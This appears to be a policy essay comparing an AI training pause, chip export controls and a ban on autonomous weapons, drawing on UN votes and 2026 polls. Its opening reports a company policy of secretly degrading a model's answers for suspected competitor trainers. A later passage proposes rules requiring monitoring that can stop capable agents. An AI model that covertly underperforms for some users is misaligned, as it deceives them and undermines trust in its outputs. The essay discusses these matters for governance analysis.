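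Companies can already control access to AI without a law. In mid-2026, Anthropic had a policy that could secretly make its model's answers worse for people who appeared to be training competing systems. It reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski (2026) objects in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic assumed it was entitled to make the decision.

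*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by fast.ai, warns that strict controls on models could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. The warning applies most to rules that let a few organisations keep building powerful AI while denying it to everyone else. A halt that also bound governments and leading companies would avoid much of the problem, unless research exceptions let some of them get ahead.

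| Measure | Who could gain power compared with a race | Who could lose power |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for all frontier companies | Enforcing governments, and companies just behind the leaders | Leading companies |
| Pause for only some of them | Leading companies that keep training | Companies that stop |
| Slowdown agreed among companies | Companies in the agreement | Customers, and any challengers the terms exclude |
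| Government power to block models | The agency and the president | Companies the president dislikes |
| Chip export denial | Supplier countries and their AI companies | Countries that cannot buy chips |
| Lasting global halt with a research ban | Enforcing governments, especially those with a veto | Researchers, chip owners and AI companies |

An effective global halt would, while it lasted, prevent the largest concentration of power that anyone in this debate describes, in which a few people command the only superintelligences. But it would immediately give inspectors and officials a smaller amount of power. This trade looks good if the halt lasts a few years and ends gradually, but worse if it lasts decades or ends in the sudden jump Belrose fears, which could give one or a few AI systems immense power.

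### Safeguards and their limits

A narrow scope is the simplest safeguard. A law could cover only large clusters and a short list of dangers, and forbid officials from using inspection records for anything else. But each time regulators lowered the size threshold to keep up with better algorithms, the law would cover more people.

An end date forces governments to justify a halt again before extending it. Finke's proposed five-year agreement has one, but governments can renew a measure indefinitely. Matthew Barnett gives the example of Germany, which suspended some nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later phased out nuclear power entirely.

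Courts could stop a president from using safety as a pretext to punish a company. Anthropic's draft would make officials persuade a judge before suspending a model. Zvi wants the government to be able to suspend a model first and the company to be able to challenge that quickly in court, because some AI failures cannot be undone. A law could combine the two approaches by making an emergency suspension lapse after a few days unless a judge confirmed it. The judge would still need reliable evidence, and Zvi expects that the government's only source inside the company would probably be an evaluator the company chose.

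If an agency chose the evaluators, companies could not pick lenient ones, but a president could fill the posts with people hostile to a particular company. Choosing evaluators at random from a licensed pool, and paying them from a fee on all frontier companies, would make both abuses harder. If evaluators could also publish their findings, outsiders could see when officials blocked a model without good evidence or ignored a dangerous one.

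State governments are another check on both Washington and the AI companies. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to halt its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. A federal law that overrode state powers would weaken this check, though it would also spare companies from conflicting rules.

These safeguards work mainly within a country. If the United States refused chips to a country that had met every safety condition, an American judge would be unlikely to overrule the refusal, and no international court could make the United States deliver the chips.

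## Why a ban on autonomous weapons is easier to justify

A rule is legitimate when those it binds have good reason to accept it. A country that has met every safety condition and still cannot buy chips has little reason to respect the rule that stops it, though it may obey because it has no choice. A rule that lacks legitimacy may still work, but people will evade it more often and enforcement will cost more.

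By this standard, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons is easier to defend than a pause or a chip embargo. Once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a United Nations committee for negotiations on rules for these weapons, while no government has enacted a pause in AI training.

### Three sources of legitimacy

A rule's legitimacy can come from its justification, the procedure that produced it, or its results. The justification has to be acceptable even to the people the rule disadvantages. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon considers a principle wrong if someone could reasonably reject it, given how it burdens that person and how the alternatives would burden others. A fair procedure gives the people bound by the rule a say, treats similar cases alike, and lets people challenge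 decisions. A rule has good results if it achieves its purpose without imposing excessive burdens.

An institution can draw legitimacy from its results even when its procedures provide little. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued that the European Union owed its legitimacy mostly to its results, because its procedures were only weakly democratic.

| | Ban on autonomous weapons | Pause in frontier training | Denial of chips to rivals |
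|---|---|---|---|
| Main justification | A machine should not choose whom to kill | A stronger model might cause a catastrophe | A rival might misuse AI or build it carelessly |
| Who decides | In the current talks, 128 states, each with a veto | In MIRI's draft treaty, a council where the United States and China have vetoes | The supplier's government |
| Who is bound | Every member, by the same rule | Every member, though few have frontier companies | Sellers, and buyers in the listed countries |
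| What the rule limits | One use of force | Computation, whatever its purpose | A product with mostly civilian uses |
| Evidence of results | Earlier weapons bans, with a mixed record | No earlier AI pause to judge by | A large gap in chips and a lead of some months |

### A wrong that people can identify

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gives humanitarian, legal and ethical reasons to limit autonomous weapons in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Its ethical objection is that these weapons in effect let machines make life-and-death decisions. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition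 of more than 300 organisations, has demanded binding rules since 2013. In Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty* (2018), the coalition called such weapons an affront to human dignity.

The argument from dignity doesn't depend on a forecast, because anyone who accepts it will object to the first attack in which a machine chooses a person to kill, even if that person is a lawful target. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer therefore advised campaigners to put dignity first in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Engineers might one day build a weapon that reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians, which would answer the humanitarian objection but not the objection from dignity.

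Autonomous weapons take no account of their victims' humanity, but many people are unconvinced that this justifies a ban. An artillery shell takes no account of it either, and the soldier who fires the shell may know nothing about the victims. If autonomous weapons turned out to kill fewer civilians, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. In 2018 Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed a treaty and wanted to explore the weapons' possible benefits. The ICRC replies that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought widespread, indiscriminate devastation. That is a good reason to distrust manufacturers' promises, but it does not show whether a carefully restricted autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier.

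The legal objection is that autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, and so cannot easily make these judgements about a particular attack. In their joint appeal of August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric added that it would become harder to establish who was responsible for errors, and called the autonomous targeting of people a "moral red line".

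The case for a pause rests on an event that may never happen. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it nearly certain, while Decker sees no realistic path to it for years. A company that agrees with Decker can object that a pause would take away its business to prevent something that won't happen. An army that opposes a ban on autonomous weapons can dispute that autonomous killing is wrong, but it can hardly claim that weapons built for that purpose will never do it.

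Supporters of a pause can also argue that AI companies already wrong people by exposing everyone to a risk of death without their consent. On Scanlon's test, a person exposed to that risk has a strong complaint. But so does a patient who will die if a pause delays a cure, and no patient has a comparable complaint against a weapons ban. People also routinely impose small risks on strangers, for example by driving, so the strength of the complaint against AI companies depends on how large the risk is, which is the point in dispute.

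The justification for denying chips to a rival is the hardest for the rival to accept, because the stated danger is that the rival would have powerful AI. A supplier could apply a more neutral rule, such as refusing chips to any country that doesn't regulate frontier training. The United States could not invoke that rule today, because it has no law regulating frontier training.

### Law and precedent

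New rules on autonomous weapons would extend law that states already accept. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross's preferred precedent is the laser protocol, which banned blinding lasers before they were widely used.

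The ban on blinding lasers shows that governments can ban a weapon early. It is less useful for predicting whether they will ban autonomous weapons, because blinding lasers were a narrow category that armies could easily do without, whereas designers can add autonomy to drones, missiles, ships and guns.

Richard Price studied how campaigners turned governments against landmines in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). He describes how they grafted the new prohibition onto norms people already held, such as the one against weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. The resulting stigma can affect countries that never sign a treaty. The United States stayed out of the 1997 landmine treaty but hardly used antipersonnel mines for decades afterwards. But stigma can weaken when people feel threatened. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that several European countries had recently withdrawn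 from the landmine treaty because of Russian threats.

Advocates of a pause have less to build on than advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that private companies cannot enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful cheap energy would be. They explain that AI lacks the stigma of nuclear technology because people associate nuclear power with bombs that levelled cities, and AI with harmless tools such as ChatGPT. They hope to change this by explaining the danger, but until people have seen a disaster, they will weigh that explanation against benefits they see every day.

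The 1974 halt to recombinant-DNA experiments is a closer precedent for a pause because scientists stopped before any accident happened, though only for a year. Drug regulation instead supports requiring developers to show that a product is safe before they sell it. Neither is a precedent for a worldwide halt lasting ten years or more.

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, objects to making precaution the general rule for AI. He lists the drawbacks of forbidding a technology until a regulator approves it, including products that never appear, higher prices, slower growth and fewer chances to learn by trial and error. He accepts that precaution may be right for specific uses with serious risks, such as automated policing with facial recognition.

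Thierer's distinction between a use and a technology helps explain why the weapons ban attracts people who would never support a pause. Thierer himself does not support the ban, because he wants the United States to have the same capabilities as its adversaries. He also predicted that pauses would fail because many countries would refuse to stop while their adversaries continued, and the same reasoning applies to weapons.

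### One use or a whole technology

A rule on autonomous weapons would forbid certain attacks and leave civilian AI alone. The ICRC does not even want to ban every autonomous weapon. It proposes two tiers:

- States would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly.
- They would restrict the others by limiting their types of target and the area, duration, circumstances and scale of their use.

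A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles could stay legal under the second tier, so the rule most people can accept is narrower than "a ban on killer robots" suggests.

A pause applies to training, before anyone has decided what to use the model for. It also needs a proxy for danger, such as training FLOP, which stops some harmless projects and misses some dangerous ones. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid another training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, though people have been able to download that model since 2024 without causing a catastrophe.

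People accept some rules based on proxies. A speed limit slows careful drivers who would be safe going faster, but it inconveniences them only a little and applies to everyone. The ICRC's limits on the area and duration of an attack are also proxies, in this case for human control. A FLOP limit is harder to accept because it could wrongly forbid a training run that might have produced something of great value.

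The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits toxic chemicals unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as industry and medicine, and kept to quantities that suit those purposes. Factories can therefore still make dual-use chemicals such as chlorine. A rule based on purpose works here because a chemical attack requires someone to intend harm. A developer could lose control of an AI system built for peaceful purposes, so a similar rule for AI would prohibit building weapons but would not prevent the accident that pause advocates fear most.

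### Equal duties and unequal ones

A weapons protocol would impose the same duties on the United States and Panama, although the United States would have to give up more because Panama has no advanced autonomous weapons. Export controls, by contrast, let the suppliers keep using the chips they deny to others, which is one reason China regards the controls as containment.

Countries can accept unequal rules if they get something in return. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons while every other member promises not to acquire any. In exchange, the other members get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations. Nearly every country has joined, though many complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promises. American chip controls offer China nothing similar in return. Amodei's proposed coalition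 comes closer, because it would admit any country that met its standards.

According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, another advantage of requiring a person to authorise every use of lethal force is that an army benefits from controlling its own weapons whatever its enemies do. A system that escalates without permission endangers its own side. A pause, by contrast, requires each state to give up an advantage and trust its rivals to do the same.

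This argument is convincing for decisions that could start or widen a war, but less so for a small drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed. That drone may be able to continue its attack only if it can choose a target by itself. Armies have a reason to want that ability, so a ban would still need some trust or enforcement.

### The votes in the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and is open to every member state, has voted on autonomous weapons four times. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* gives the 2023 result. *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* covers 2024 and comes from Stop Killer Robots, which also published the 2025 result. The latest figures come from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

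| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views and write a report. The 2026 resolution called for negotiations on rules, and almost as many states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the states that abstained. The United States had not opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained on it.

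The United States' objections appear to go beyond weapons. In 2025 it voted against a separate resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it feared that the text would lead towards a global governance regime. A treaty to pause AI would need much more global governance than a ban on one kind of weapon would.

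### The Seventh Review Conference

A committee vote cannot create a treaty, and most of the detailed talks have taken place among the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus. A majority of the parties wanted negotiations as early as 2018 but could not get them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations at the 2021 review conference. Forty countries were then calling for new law. By August 2026, 130 were, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

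On 5 September, government experts finished three years of work on a possible text on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the text's statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on weakening the text. It lost its references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and no longer covered design and development.

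Stop Killer Robots had already complained that the draft did not address weapons that target people. So negotiators had made the most progress on compliance with existing law, and had left out much of the moral argument that makes a ban attractive to the public.

Before the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules, while the United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Russia stopped the conference from adopting an agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. No other state supported Russia, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports, but one objection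 was enough under the consensus rule.

The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Members gave the government experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, again by consensus, and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reported.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews reported that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The new mandate is more substantial than the 2021 mandate, which provided for ten days of discussion in 2022, but governments with a veto can use the next two years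 to delay.

Reports conflict on whether some countries wanted binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's account, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. IBTimes UK cites an NPR report that puts France and Germany among at least 50 countries demanding a strict timetable for binding rules. Governments can support human control in a joint statement and still resist a treaty, so counts of supporters probably overstate how many would sign one.

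China is a similar case. It says it would support a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", and it abstained in the October vote. But The Guardian reported that in Geneva it supported, or was open to, a new protocol.

### Why wide support has not been enough

The supporters could bypass the veto. Article 8 of the convention lets any state propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the 128 parties agree, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it. By September, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate, more than the 65 needed. The supporters could also work through the General Assembly or start an independent process, as governments did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so if Russia and the United States stayed out, supporters could only hope that stigma would influence them.

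The talks also show that a procedure can give every state an equal say and still seem unfair. Russia used its veto to keep others from speaking, and negotiators shut non-member states and campaigners out of many discussions. Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president in protest on the last day.

Weapons bans are also hard to define. A remotely controlled drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses each target, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI. Public information often does not show how much a person was involved in an attack, according to the Anews explainer on the talks. This helps explain why Stop Killer Robots says armies have deployed autonomous weapons in Ukraine, while experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026) knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon directly targeted people.

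Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported in 2021 that negotiators were also unsure how far the restrictions should reach, since AI has both civilian and military uses. An inspector might find that two armies have the same drone and image-recognition software, and that only a setting determines whether an operator must approve each strike. Counting the chips in a large data centre would be easier. A weapons ban may therefore be harder to verify than a pause, even though it is easier to justify.

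A pause would also need fewer participants at first. The United States and China, with help from a few countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines, could stop nearly all frontier training without asking the other 120 or so parties to the weapons convention. But they would be deciding for everyone else, and so far neither government is willing to pause.

### What the public says about a pause

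Advocates of a pause can reply that ordinary people already accept their reasons. Five American surveys from September and October 2026 found widespread concern, though support for a pause varied with the options respondents were given. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports the highest figure, 68%, for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence, so the figure does not measure support for a pause alone.

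The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey for Politico in which the research firm Public First gave 2,064 American adults a simpler choice. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents more options. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports one by YouGov.

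| Survey in the United States | What it asked, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Pause more powerful AI to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| YouGov, 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | How should AI development proceed? | Slowing down was the preferred course; very few wanted a complete stop |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | What should happen to powerful AI while people assess its safety? | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |
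| AP-NORC, published 8 October | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

When the main alternative was to continue, 48 percent of people wanted a pause, compared with 30 percent when they could also choose to slow down. The surveys had different samples and wording, so the options may not explain the whole difference. But it seems that many people who choose a pause over continuing would be content with a slowdown. In Quinnipiac's survey, 77 percent chose one of the two answers that favored going slower.

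Americans also want things that a pause might put at risk. In the Quinnipiac survey, 81 percent said safety should come before staying ahead in innovation, but 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. CBS found that most people wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. A government could satisfy both wishes with a verified joint slowdown, but not by pausing alone.

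Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 respondents in each country. The Ukrainian news site Irtafax reports that between 45 and 51 percent in the six countries favoured a pause, while 31 to 40 percent wanted to continue. Between 55 and 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. These answers suggest that the fear is not confined to a few researchers, but they do not show that it is correct. They also come only from wealthy Western countries, while a global pause would bind people in China, India and Nigeria too.

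People who support the same general aim can also disagree about who should act. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to comply with independent safety standards and that 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. These results support outside inspection much more strongly than any particular limit on training.

### Warnings from developers and appeals from governments

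In their August appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric argue that states cannot stay passive when the people who build autonomous weapons are calling for limits. Advocates of a pause can say the same about frontier AI, citing the employees' July statement and the company heads' support for slowing down. Such warnings are most credible when they go against the speaker's interest. Critics suspect the companies would profit from the rules they propose, but that suspicion applies less to an employee who resigns. However, these warnings mostly support pacing development rather than pausing it.

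Governments have so far promised much less on general AI than on weapons. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

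Two weeks later, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had already set a deadline of the end of 2026 for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, which governments missed despite more than a decade of preparatory talks.

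The difference between 163 states and six exaggerates the gap in support. Nearly every government gets a vote on a UN resolution, and voting for it requires little of them, whereas only governments that choose to take part sign a declaration. But even the Paris Call's signatories did not endorse a pause or a limit on training. Governments that want general AI to be safe have agreed on testing and reporting, but have not yet accepted a common rule about what nobody may build.

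### How a pause or a chip rule could become more legitimate

A pause would be easier to justify if it began by banning conduct that people can recognise as reckless. Governments could forbid companies to run capable agents without monitoring that can stop them, or to let AI build its successor without people understanding the result. OpenAI's unmonitored hacking tests would have broken the first rule, regardless of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. A compute limit could then apply to companies that could not show they followed these rules. The limit would still be crude, but a company would know what it had done wrong and how to get the restriction lifted.

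Narrow limits would also leave fewer people with a reasonable complaint. Yudkowsky and Soares propose exempting medical AI, and they point out that better verification would let governments permit more activities during a halt. Being able to appeal to an independent panel would help developers whose harmless projects exceeded the limit.

Countries without frontier companies also need a reason to accept a halt. They could get a vote on when it ends, access to existing models and a share of any medical tools that researchers develop in the meantime. The Australian Institute of International Affairs thinks middle powers could draft common rules for AI, since rivals find it easier to accept neutral language than each other's proposals. The review conference suggests members should not decide everything by consensus. Requiring a large majority that includes both the United States and China would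 keep smaller states from blocking a decision, though either of those two still could.

The largest improvement to chip restrictions would be to apply the same test to every buyer. A supplier could sell to any company, Chinese or American, that accepted the same inspections and training limits. It could also publish its reasons for each refusal and let an outside panel review them. It would also have to stop trading licences for minerals or a share of sales, because buyers cannot believe that a rule protects everyone's safety if the supplier waives it for money.

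Equal terms would have a drawback for supporters of the current controls. If Chinese companies could qualify for the best chips by following the rules, the United States would give up much of the lead that Amodei wants to protect. In return, it would gain a rule that China had some reason to keep, but only if inspectors could detect cheating before Chinese companies used the better chips to make up the time they had lost.
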